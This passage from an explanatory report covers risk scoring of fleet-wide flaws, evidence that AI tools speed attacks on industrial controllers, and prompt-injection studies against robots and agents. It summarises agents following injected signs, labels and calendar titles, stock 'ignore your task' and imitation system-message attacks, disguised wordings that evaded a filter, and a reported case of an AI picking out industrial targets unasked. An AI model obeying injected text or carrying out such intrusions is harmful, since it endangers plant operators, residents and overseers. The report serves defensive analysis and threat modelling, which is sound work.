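for the worn parts and

$$10{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 316$$

for the shared key. With worn parts, the company loses about ten taxis a year, and the chance of losing 30 or more is about one in four million. It can keep some spares and carry on. With the shared key, it loses nothing in most years, but in one year out of 1,000 it loses every taxi.

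An analyst who scores a single taxi would record the same probability and harm in both cases. The equal averages also understate the risk of the shared key, because 10,000 stopped taxis do more than 10,000 times as much harm as one. If tow trucks can clear 200 taxis a day, the last one blocks its street for 50 days. Attackers also have a reason to look for shared faults, since one success gives them the whole fleet.

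CVSS scores don't reflect how many customers a flaw affects, because FIRST, which maintains CVSS, puts that number outside its scope. DREAD, an older method from Microsoft, included it as one of five factors: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Trend Micro's *The Cybersecurity Blind Spots of Connected Cars* used DREAD to sort remote attacks on cars into low, medium and high risk. But discoverability is a questionable factor, because it can make a flaw seem less urgent when it is hard to find, even though other attackers can reuse the flaw once someone has found it.

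ISO/SAE 21434 allows analysts to account for fleet-wide harm, but they have to remember to do it. They can write "hundreds of taxis stop at once" as a separate damage scenario and add impact categories for the company's losses. Breier and Hou explicitly ask whether an attack on one unit yields something that works on others, such as a shared key. If it does, they require stronger evidence that the hardware can resist the attack.

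The company can also change the system so that one successful attack reaches fewer taxis. If it divides the fleet into ten groups with separate keys, and losing one key does not change the chance of losing another, the average loss stays at 10 but the standard deviation falls from 316 to 100. Someone who has extracted one key will find the next one easier to extract, so the improvement would be smaller. The fleet server still needs all ten keys to send its commands, so an intruder there could stop every taxi.

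## What AI tools change for an attacker

The taxis' shared key got a low feasibility rating mainly because extracting it would take an expert up to six months. An AI tool that did much of this work would change the rating. The attack-potential method counts five kinds of effort, and AI doesn't affect them equally. AI can plausibly reduce the time, skill and inside knowledge an attack needs, because much of that effort goes into reading, reasoning and writing code. But it can't put a transmitter within range of a train, turn the key switch on a PLC or make a pump fill a tank faster.

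Defenders of industrial plants have traditionally had time to find intruders before they do damage. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that attackers must spend long periods on reconnaissance in industrial networks, and recommended a government team to hunt for them there. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant explored it for a week and still failed to connect to some of the motor drives. If AI cuts that week to an afternoon, such a team would have far less time to find the intruders.

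### What attackers have already done

In August 2026, NSA, CISA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that target Siemens PLCs in the United States. The attackers use internet scanning services to find PLCs with outdated software or weak protection. Their scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a PLC's memory, settings and ladder logic. The attackers build them from public software and published information about known flaws, so the AI saves them work but does not reveal new weaknesses. The targeted models include safety controllers, the kind of equipment the Triton attackers tried to alter.

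The advisory reports no physical damage and says the attackers are probably still exploring and preparing. It says AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such tools, but doesn't say how long the scripts took to write or how much the attackers already knew. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI against industrial controllers, but weak evidence of how much AI helps them.

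In January 2026, an attacker used AI in an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The security firm Gambit Security had uncovered a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations, and Dragos assessed the industrial side. According to the news site Claw Times, Dragos found that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did most of the technical work and identified industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. Help Net Security adds that the AI built no new exploit and that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

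The AI picked out the target without being asked, which may matter as much as the time it saved. An intruder who came for office data could learn from the AI that the same network might lead to a water plant. But the intruder in this case didn't reach one, and nobody has publicly linked AI to the attacks that disrupted American water utilities or the British gas generator in 2026.

### From a reachable PLC to a physical effect

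Laboratory tests give better measurements. The most careful one, *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), starts after the attacker has reached a PLC. It connected four real PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of processes such as a heated tank. An AI agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some readings from the process. The agent had to work out the protocol, find the relevant memory locations and decide what to write there, with no help during the run. Each run lasted at most an hour or 100 actions.

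To succeed, an agent had to sustain a disturbance. In the heating process, for example, it had to keep the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds, although the PLC's own program forced cooling above 135°C. A separate program scored each run from recorded network traffic and process data, so an agent couldn't succeed just by claiming it had. The researchers ran each of five models three times on each combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

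| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote data to the PLC | 141 |
| Wrote to a memory location that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents succeeded in 31% of runs. In 98 of the failures, they never read valid data, nearly always on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs, whose protocols were harder to use. In another 62, they wrote to a relevant location but couldn't achieve and sustain the intended effect. Very few runs failed after the agents had read valid data but before they wrote to a relevant location, because the researchers had deliberately left these PLCs writable.

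Agents seem to have difficulty reading data mostly because they lack knowledge. Given a simulated PLC with a single Modbus connection, they wrote to a relevant location in all 60 runs. Sustaining the effect depends on the physical process, but more detailed process readings helped, raising the success rate after a relevant write from 44% to 64% across 90 matched pairs of runs.

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and at least once with every combination of PLC and process. The other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15 of their 48 runs. GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 95% of the runs where it made a relevant write (38 of 40), compared with 38% for the other models combined (37 of 97).

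These results are the best evidence that AI reduces the knowledge an attacker needs. A plant's owner might treat the map of a PLC's memory as confidential, and the attack-potential method gives 7 points for that. GPT 5.5 usually worked out enough of the map by experimenting, so an analyst should hesitate to award those points for a PLC that an attacker can reach and write to.

The physical result was modest, however. Each goal was a state that the PLC's program did not guard against. In one process, the agent had to keep a tank more than 85% full, while the program intervened only at 90%. The researchers had checked beforehand that every goal was achievable. They did not test equipment damage or the response of human operators, and a real plant may also have relays and safety systems that prevent the dangerous states.

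### Getting to the controller

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, which includes ordinary office-type systems that an attacker has to get through. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in those ordinary systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version then completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

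A 30% success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

In a real plant, failed attempts might alert someone. Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network.

Attackers often enter a plant through the company's office network, so AISI's results on office networks matter too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over its research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The best model in PLCBench is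 older than all three, so the failure rates reported there may already be out of date.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The network had automated protection but no staff responding to alarms. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results offered no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

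Booz Allen's October 2026 study used real industrial equipment and involved people more closely. The company set up its Virginia laboratory like a factory, with PLCs, operator screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that Booz Allen tested two leading models, which it declined to name. Staff gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect.

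The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, the models found and moved the robotic arm within minutes. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. Help Net Security says such work used to require several specialists and days of effort.

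The models also recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong version of an operator screen, detected that nothing had changed in the control room, then found the version in use and took it over. It also found one SCADA gateway already logged in to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. An attacker who controlled that gateway could send commands to the PLCs and falsify what the operators saw.

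Firewalls, segmentation and security software delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models often found another method or route, but every delay gives defenders more time to respond.

Booz Allen chose the objectives itself, and Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that only independent replication could establish how widely the results apply. Eight successes under chosen conditions are weak evidence of how often such attacks would fail elsewhere. The people approving each step could also have stopped mistakes that would have alerted a real plant, even if they never suggested a better move. The company also has a commercial interest because it sells a product for misleading AI attackers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*.

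Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out. The security firm Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about simulated industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks. The three best models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, did so in 36%. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts the top three models' rate of full success at only 18% to 32%. The models sometimes omitted essential steps or assumed access they didn't have.

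These studies provide the least evidence about whether AI makes access easier to get. PLCBench and the AISI tests gave the models a network connection to the target, and no study required the models to get near a machine or obtain special radio equipment. However, AI can make brief access more useful by shortening attacks. If a contractor's remote connection is open for an hour, an attacker could complete a 16-minute attack but not a two-day one.

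### Rescoring the taxis' shared key

Published instructions for extracting the shared key would cut the attack's total from 23 points to 4. If AI could have the same effect without those instructions, by reducing the time needed from six months to a week (17 points to 1) and the skill needed from expert to proficient (6 points to 3), the attack's feasibility would rise from low to high. This is hypothetical, because nobody has tested AI on such a key.

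Booz Allen's fast runs and the Siemens advisory are the evidence that AI tools reduce the time an attacker needs. The evidence that they reduce the expertise needed is the advisory's claim and the success of the PLCBench agents, which had no human help during their runs but started with the PLC's address, a description of the process and a goal. None of these cases involved extracting a key from a chip on a workbench. AI could help the buyer of a scrapped telematics unit search its software for a flaw that reveals the key. If the key is in protected hardware, the buyer may have to open the unit, connect instruments and repeat physical trials, and AI would save less time on that work.

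The two changes don't contribute equally to the new rating:

| Supposition | Points for time and expertise | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help | 17 + 6 = 23 | Low |
| AI reduces only the expertise needed | 17 + 3 = 20 | Low |
| AI reduces only the time, to a month | 4 + 6 = 10 | High |
| AI reduces the time to a week and the expertise needed | 1 + 3 = 4 | High |

The rating therefore depends almost entirely on time. Even if extracting the key still takes an expert, cutting the time from six months to one is enough to make the rating high. The taxi company can give each taxi its own key without first deciding whether AI can replace experts.

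AI helps less with attacks that need difficult access or special equipment. Suppose an attacker has to reach a guarded machine during a rare opportunity (10 points) with bespoke equipment (7 points). Even if AI reduced the points for time, expertise and knowledge to zero, the remaining 17 points would mean medium feasibility. Adding the 4 points from the taxi example brings the total to 21, so feasibility is still low.

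### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use these models too, with the advantage that they already have the plant's drawings and passwords and can test a copy of its equipment for as long as they like. PLCBench's agents did better when they had more information about the process, so an agent working for the owner might find a dangerous combination of settings before an attacker does. Anthropic, which ran a simulated attack in the summer of 2025 to help improve defences, says better models could help both attackers and defenders. AISI notes that defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

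But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and industrial plants are slow to install fixes. Suppose a plant installs updates only at its yearly shutdown, and a manufacturer publishes a fix on a random day of the year. Attackers study the fix and need $a$ months to build an attack on plants that haven't installed it. The average time for which the plant is open to that attack is

$$\frac{(12 - a)^2}{24} \text{ months}$$

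Suppose a plant can install security fixes only during its yearly shutdown, and a flaw is equally likely to be disclosed at any point in the year. If attackers need six months to build an attack, the plant is exposed to it for 1.5 months on average, because the shutdown comes first in half of the cases and the exposure averages three months in the rest. If AI cuts the attackers' work to a week, the average rises to about 5.8 months. An office that installs the fix within three days is safe from the attack in both cases, so the same improvement in AI harms the plant much more.

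Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. Plants can seldom act that quickly, and NSA, CISA and other agencies tell owners of Siemens PLCs to test updates in a separate environment before installing them in production. Taking a controller offline may be impossible if staff need to operate it remotely.

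Faster patching also wouldn't have prevented much of what the models did in Booz Allen's laboratory, because a patch doesn't replace a default password. Owners can change default passwords, disconnect PLCs from the internet, and turn on write protection where the equipment has it, all without waiting for the manufacturer. But someone still has to find every controller and check that each change doesn't interrupt the process.

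Defenders may gain more from detecting attacks. Industrial equipment tends to exchange the same kinds of message every day, so unusual traffic stands out. The Siemens advisory recommends looking for connections from unfamiliar computers and changes that match no work order. AI agents can also generate a lot of conspicuous traffic. On the Beckhoff PLC, agents found the service but never read valid data in 48 runs, and they used all 100 permitted actions in 40 of those runs. Booz Allen reports that its methods for misleading AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95%, though the company ran the test itself and sells the approach.

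An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond in time. A small water utility might not reach its contractor by phone within 16 minutes. If an attacker tries to overflow the water tower, filling the last metre still takes two hours, which may be long enough for someone to drive there and switch off the pump. But if the attacker controls a robotic arm, a person standing next to it may have less than a second to react.

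## How text and images can steer an AI agent that controls machines

If an AI agent has permission to move a robotic arm, an attacker may be able to move the arm by putting the right words where the agent will read or hear them, without breaking into the arm's controller. Researchers have steered agents this way with printed signs, spoken sentences and calendar invitations. Most of these tests took place in simulation, but in one the agent opened the windows of a real apartment.

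### The agent's command path

Suppose a worker asks a warehouse robot to take a box to the loading bay. The request passes through several steps before a wheel turns:

1. The worker types the request.
2. Software collects information about the robot's surroundings, such as camera images, a text description of its range readings or a delivery note.
3. A program joins the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and this information into one input, the prompt.
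4. The model reads the prompt and writes the next action, such as "drive to the loading bay".
5. Other software turns that output into a tool call with an exact destination.
6. The controller calculates how fast each wheel should turn.
7. The motors turn the wheels, the cameras record the new position, and the loop returns to step 2.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such robots, calls step 5 "translation". This step somewhat limits what an attacker can do, because a robot can't carry out an action it has no function for.

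In an ordinary control loop, a false speed reading gives the controller the wrong speed for the car but doesn't change its target speed. An AI agent's readings $y$ can contain text, and that text can lead the agent to replace its target, the setpoint $r$. An outsider who can influence the readings therefore has some of the power that access to the settings channel would give.

### Instructions and data in one stream

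A language model reads its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers can show which part came from the developer and which from a delivery note, but the model learns how much weight to give these markers only from training examples. Prompt injection works because nothing in the model's basic design prevents a sentence in the delivery note from working as an instruction.

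Images have the same problem. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a model that reads both text and images with a formula that amounts to

$$o = L(V(I),\, T(p))$$

where $I$ is the image, $p$ the text prompt and $o$ the output. The encoders $V$ and $T$ turn the image and the text into the same kind of numbers, and the language model $L$ processes them together. Words on a sign in the image can therefore affect the output much as typed words do.

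Anyone who can write something the agent will read has a control channel to the machine, even without network access. Burbano and colleagues used printed signs. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) used the titles of calendar invitations. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) considered notices on a kitchen counter that a household robot might read. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) placed text labels in front of a robot's camera.

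When the agent follows such text, it sends the resulting command with its own valid credentials, so checks like those on the horn command would not block the command.

Some text should change what a machine does. A driverless car has to respond to a road worker's sign, for example, so developers can't have the agent ignore everything it reads. Researchers have also jailbroken robots, which means getting the model to break its safety rules, often through the same interface that an ordinary user has.

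### Acceptance, command and harm

"Attack success" can refer to three outcomes: the model accepts the outsider's instruction, the agent's software issues a valid command, or the machine does harm. Papers often don't distinguish between them, although each can occur without the next. According to Huang and colleagues, older jailbreak methods often fail on robots because the model calls functions that don't exist. Whether a valid command does harm depends on the machine's surroundings.

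The probability of harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{accept}) \times P(\text{command} \mid \text{accept}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{command})$$

If a model accepts 90% of attacks, 90% of those produce a valid command, and 10% of those commands do harm, then about 8% of attacks do harm. A study that measured only acceptance would report 90%. The share of commands that do harm isn't fixed, because an attacker who uses a sign can place it where harm is more likely.

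| Test | Setting | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, sign near a robot car | Photographs from a real car's camera | Acceptance: the model chose to drive on | GPT-4o 88–93%; InternVL 42–54% |
| Burbano and colleagues, sign on a roof | Simulated drone flight | Movement: the drone went to the unsafe roof | 92% of runs |
| Dorzhiev, text on a label | Simulated wheeled robot | Valid command: the robot headed for the wrong zone | 84% of 1,500 runs |
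| Nagaraja and colleagues, text in the task or observations | One robot in a simulated kitchen | Executed action: at least part of the harmful goal | 54 of 80 runs |
| Nassi and colleagues, calendar invitation | Real apartment | Physical effect: windows, boiler and lights | Demonstrated, without a rate |

None of these tests injured anyone or damaged real equipment.

### Signs in front of a camera

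A sign with a written command doesn't always steer an AI agent. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, a driving system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but it followed the same word when the researchers changed the sign's colours.

The team therefore automated the search for effective signs. A language model proposed short phrases, and the team tested each on the target model using several images. Another program then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. The attacker must know the target's task and instructions and be able to query the model, but doesn't need to know its internal workings.

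The choice of words usually mattered most. When GPT-4o had to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, well-chosen phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimising the colours as well raised this to about 73%. A poorly chosen word with optimised colours succeeded only 6% of the time.

The signs also worked on images that the search had not used. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 71% of the landing images, 82% of the driving images and 91% of the images in which a drone had to identify a police car. For InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, the figures were 52%, 51% and 67%. But even without any sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for 33% of the driving images, so the attack added only 18 percentage points.

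In the test with a real robot car, the team parked a second robot car directly in front of it, so the right answer was to stop. GPT-4o chose to drive on 4% of the time without a sign, 88% of the time with a printed sign on the parked car, and 93% of the time with a sign to one side. The team measured how often the model accepted the sign's instruction by scoring its answers to photographs, and did not count collisions. A separate emergency brake might still have stopped the car.

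In one of these cases, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer even though its written reasoning included the risk that the car might hit something if it moved forward. The reasoning then used the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe.

In the simulated drone landing, the model's choice also determined where the drone flew. Without a sign, the model always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone flew there in 92% of runs, even though the viewing angle and light changed. This was the closest the study came to measuring harm, but it didn't measure damage to the drone.

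Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by can read. All these results come from general-purpose models, including GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models, or models trained for driving, might respond differently.

### From a label to a moving robot

Dorzhiev traced the path further, to the velocity command. His simulated robot ran on ROS 2, widely used software for connecting a robot's parts. The robot read a label with its camera, converted the image to text and passed the text to a language model, which chose zone A or zone B. Other software turned that choice into a speed for the wheels.

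He tested five models with three forms of attack, 100 times each. In one form, he openly told the model to ignore its task. In the others, he imitated a system message or the formatting that separates parts of a prompt.

| Model | Open order to ignore the task | Imitation system message | Imitation prompt formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
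| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n, about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attack counted as successful if the robot headed for zone B instead of zone A, and neither zone was dangerous. The robot was also easier to attack because it took its ordinary orders from labels too, so someone who could replace a label could presumably redirect it just by writing a different order. A robot that takes orders only from its owner might be harder to redirect.

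The attack also worked through speech. Dorzhiev ran synthetic recordings through transcription software, which transcribed one with a word error rate of 92%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still sent the robot to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out. Background noise is therefore not a dependable defence, because enough of the meaning can survive for the attack to work.

In another test, Dorzhiev fed false laser range readings into the robot's internal messaging system, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped as he intended in all 90 runs. The readings contained invented obstacles but no instructions, so this attack is closer to ordinary sensor spoofing. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with that access could also send velocity commands directly. False readings would be harder to detect afterwards, because the robot would appear in the logs to be reacting sensibly to obstacles.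 Turning on the messaging system's authentication would keep outsiders from sending either false readings or velocity commands.

### Attempted and executed actions

Nagaraja and colleagues recorded what the model attempted and what the simulator carried out separately. Their software, LLaMAR, used GPT-4o-mini to plan household tasks, such as putting food in a fridge. They added hostile text to either the task or the robot's observations. They wrote the text into the prompt instead of having a camera read it, so their rates are an upper limit for attacks that use real notices.

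The rate of executed harmful actions averaged only two percentage points below the rate of attempted ones, so the translation step stopped almost none of them. This is consistent with a simulator whose ordinary functions include breaking a mug, but a robot with fewer functions could block more harmful actions.

Longer sequences of actions were harder to cause. When the text arrived through the observations, the robot completed on average 63% of a two-step goal (breaking a mug and an egg) but only 15% of a four-step goal (putting a knife in a microwave). Text in the task worked better for the longer goal because the robot's planning module could read it.

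Of the 80 attacks on a single robot, only six had no effect on either the task or the harmful goal. In another 20, the robot completed neither its task nor any of the harmful goal. Those attacks may still have prevented useful work, although the robot sometimes failed its task without any attack. A false report that the fridge was leaking had the same result in nine of ten runs. In ten of the 80, the robot completed both its task and at least part of the harmful goal. An owner who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed those ten.

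The simulator is a poor guide to physical harm. It doesn't model fire or injury, so the runs show that the robot put a knife in a microwave, for example, but not what would have happened next. It also let the robot slice an egg that it had already broken.

### How one robot's input affects another

LLaMAR can control several robots with one model call that reads all their observations and chooses an action for each. When Nagaraja and colleagues placed hostile text only in the first robot's observations, the second robot helped pursue the harmful goal in all five runs. When they placed the text in the second robot's observations instead, the first robot never did.

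They attribute this to the order of the robots in the prompt, and suggest that the model had chosen the first robot's action before it read the text. That can't be the whole explanation if the prompt contains every robot's observations, because a model reads its entire prompt before it writes anything. The order may still influence which robot the model assigns to the work.

Giving each robot its own model call reduced the spread. In a new comparison, the second robot joined in during three of five runs with a shared call and none of five with separate calls. Five runs are few, however. If the true rate were 45%, the chance of seeing no cases in five would still be

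$$(1 - 0.45)^5 \approx 5\%$$

The first robot also went on following the hostile text in its own observations, since separate calls do nothing about that.

The team then tried to defeat its own defence with 12 new versions of the text. The first 11, tried once each, did not make the second robot do anything harmful. The twelfth presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food the robot was moving. It reached the second robot through the robots' shared memory, and in one of five runs that robot broke the egg after finishing its real task. Separate memories would close this route, but the robots would lose information that helps them work together.

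### A calendar invitation and a window

Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistant, already in public use, on their own accounts. The assistant used one model to plan the work and specialised agents to carry it out, including one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices.

1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asked the assistant about upcoming events, and the calendar agent returned the title with the rest.
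3. The title entered the planning model's context, where it could work as an instruction.
4. The victim sent an ordinary reply, such as thanks, and the planning model called the smart-home agent.
5. That agent opened the windows, started the boiler or switched on the lights.

Google had designed the system so that only the planning model could start another agent, but this didn't help because the hostile text reached the planning model itself. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and calendar settings that let the attacker's invitation appear in the victim's calendar.

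The team's videos of these attacks show that they can work, but not how often. The devices did what a genuine user might have asked, so the harm depended on the circumstances. For example, an open window matters most if a burglar is waiting or nobody is at home.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google said it had added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that detect prompt injection. It said that internal testing had validated these changes. Google's statement also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks in a real apartment.

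Nassi and colleagues also estimated that a set of defences would lower the likelihood of these attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely". They based this estimate on how much effort they thought an attacker would need, not on new attacks against the repaired assistant, so it doesn't confirm that Google's fixes work.

### Training and filters against prompt injection

Google's classifiers try to recognise hostile text. A confirmation request, one of several checks outside the model, still works if they miss it, provided that the user reads the request. Relying on the model or an input filter is harder because either must recognise an attack from its content.

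Training can help models resist familiar wording. In Dorzhiev's tests, two models never followed an explicit order to ignore their task, but both followed every attack that imitated a system message or prompt formatting. Their resistance may therefore have covered little more than certain phrases. Larger models weren't necessarily safer, since the 70-billion-parameter model followed every attack. But most sizes had only one model, so the tests can't establish a trend between size and resistance.

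Dorzhiev also built a two-stage filter. Fixed rules checked for suspicious words and formatting, and blocked any message that mentioned both zones. A second language model judged other suspicious messages. The filter stopped all the known attacks and allowed all 20 harmless commands in a small test.

He then wrote 19 disguised attacks to get past the filter and tried each 30 times. They succeeded in 58 of 570 runs, or 10.2%. Two of the 19 accounted for all the successes, one working in all 30 runs and the other in 28. The average therefore makes the filter look stronger than it is, because an attacker who could test all 19 beforehand would use one of those two and succeed almost every time.

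The fixed rules flagged neither attack, so both went straight to the robot without reaching the second model. Dorzhiev could add rules for both, but an attacker could then look for another wording. Sending every message to the second model would close this gap but slow the robot down, and that model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

The rule about the two zones was the most effective part of the filter, and it suits this robot's very simple job. But a warehouse robot that carries boxes from one zone to another would need to accept messages that name both zones. The 20 harmless commands each named only one zone, so they didn't test for this problem.

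Other model-level remedies make the machine less useful. Burbano and colleagues consider removing text from images or accepting instructions only from authenticated people. Either could work in a household with a few known users, but a car on a public street may need to follow a sign from a stranger it cannot authenticate. They suggest that an agent should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its state, surroundings and mission. This is sensible, but GPT-4o's answer in the parked-car example shows that a model can identify the danger and still follow the sign.

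Evidence on attackers who adapt is limited. Dorzhiev tested one filter of his own design, and Nagaraja and colleagues made only a few runs against separate calls. Yet both found a way through after at most 19 attempts at rewording. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold.

### Stormbreaker

Many of these results would change with the arrangement of the prompt, the available tools or the robot's task. A test that compares models on a fixed set of problems misses this because it changes only the model. In July 2026 the US Energy Department announced Stormbreaker, a testbed it developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and AI agents in power systems and other OT.

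The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two testing methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the system, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the model fails.

A utility could use the first method to test whether an agent that ignores hostile text in a maintenance report still ignores it after gaining a tool that opens breakers. It could use the second to try increasingly well-disguised text. These are only possible uses, because the announcement doesn't mention prompt injection specifically. The department says operators can use the testbed to study both defensive and hostile uses of AI, and it invites utilities, grid operators and equipment suppliers to take part. The announcement includes no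 test results.

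## Where existing threat models fit AI agents and where they do not

A company that puts an AI agent in charge of its machines may already have a threat model for them, written when people gave the orders. Most of that model is still useful, but its assumptions about whoever gives the orders are weak.

### STRIDE applied to a robot

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) makes the best case for keeping existing threat-modeling methods. It applies STRIDE to a design for a ground robot that a language model directs. A server near the robot collects sensor data and writes the prompt, a model in a provider's cloud returns a plan, and the server turns the plan into commands that it sends to the robot by radio.

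They drew two trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot. The language model is outside both, and they treat it as an adviser whose output may always be unsafe. This lets them apply STRIDE without having to predict what the model will do. They then examined six crossings where data enters or leaves the protected parts:

| Crossing | Example of a threat |
|---|---|
| User and server | Someone with a stolen login types a hostile instruction |
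| Server and cloud model | An attacker on the network swaps a safe plan for a harmful one |
| Outside camera and server | Someone replaces the video or places text in view |
| Outside services and the system | A compromised service returns false map data |
| Server and robot | An attacker replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | A false satellite signal misplaces the robot |

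The threats fall into three categories. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords and altered messages. Adversarial threats are inputs designed to make vision software misidentify what is in an image. Conversational threats include prompt injection, jailbreaks and "excessive agency", in which the agent has more power than its task requires. All three can occur on the same connection, such as the radio link between server and robot, so separate teams of network, vision and language specialists could each miss part of an attack.

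Nagaraja and colleagues also traced three attack chains from an outsider to an unsafe movement:

1. A user types a hostile instruction. The server checks only its format, the model returns a dangerous plan, and the server sends the robot the commands.
2. Someone places text in front of the outside camera. The vision software includes it in a description of the scene, and the model treats it as an instruction.
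3. The cloud model consults an outside service, which falsely replies that a safety rule no longer applies. This exchange happens inside the provider's systems, so the robot's owner has no record of it.

If the server stores the hostile text in its memory, the same text can affect later plans without any further action by the attacker.

Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that nothing between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. This conclusion applies to the design they drew, and a server that enforced a speed limit would change it. They did not test the analysis on a physical robot, and they left out poisoned training data and groups of robots. Each attack chain is supported by at least one published attack, which makes it plausible but doesn't show how often the whole chain would work. All of these threats still fit STRIDE's existing categories, with prompt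 injection classed as tampering and excessive agency as elevation of privilege.

### An AI dispatcher for the taxis

Suppose the company with 500 driverless taxis replaces its control room operators with an AI agent. The agent watches the camera images, reads messages from passengers and road notices from the police, and can call a tool that sends stop commands. A human supervisor writes its instructions and can overrule it.

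When an AI agent controls a taxi fleet, the harms in the existing threat model stay the same, since a taxi that stops in the wrong place is just as dangerous whoever stopped it. The command's route from the fleet server to the brakes also stays the same. The assets now include the agent's instructions, its memory and the model it runs on. The main addition is a trust boundary where outsiders' text enters the agent's prompt.

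The list of attackers now also includes any passenger who can send a message and anyone who can hold up a sign in front of a taxi. These people can attack without an account and without breaking into anything.

The old diagram gave 83 combinations of element and STRIDE category. The agent takes the place of the operator's console, so there are still six processes. The supervisor replaces the operator as an outside party, and passengers and police bring the total to three. The agent's memory is a third data store, and there are three new data flows, which makes 16. The count is now

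$$3 \times 2 + 6 \times 6 + 3 \times 3 + 16 \times 3 = 99$$

That is about a fifth more work, which is manageable.

The attack tree changes more. After the company improved its login devices, the cheapest way to stop 200 taxis took 20 days. Suppose an attacker needs three days to find wording that makes the agent send the commands, and one day to get the text into its input. (These figures are invented, like the others in the tree.) The cheapest attack is now

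$$\min(5 + 55,\; 60 + 30,\; 20,\; 3 + 1) = 4 \text{ days}$$

and the better login devices do nothing to prevent it.

### What carries over

Access control works much as before. The agent should have its own account, because if it shares one with the supervisor, nobody can tell afterwards which of them stopped a taxi. The server should check every command the agent sends, just as it checked the operators' commands.

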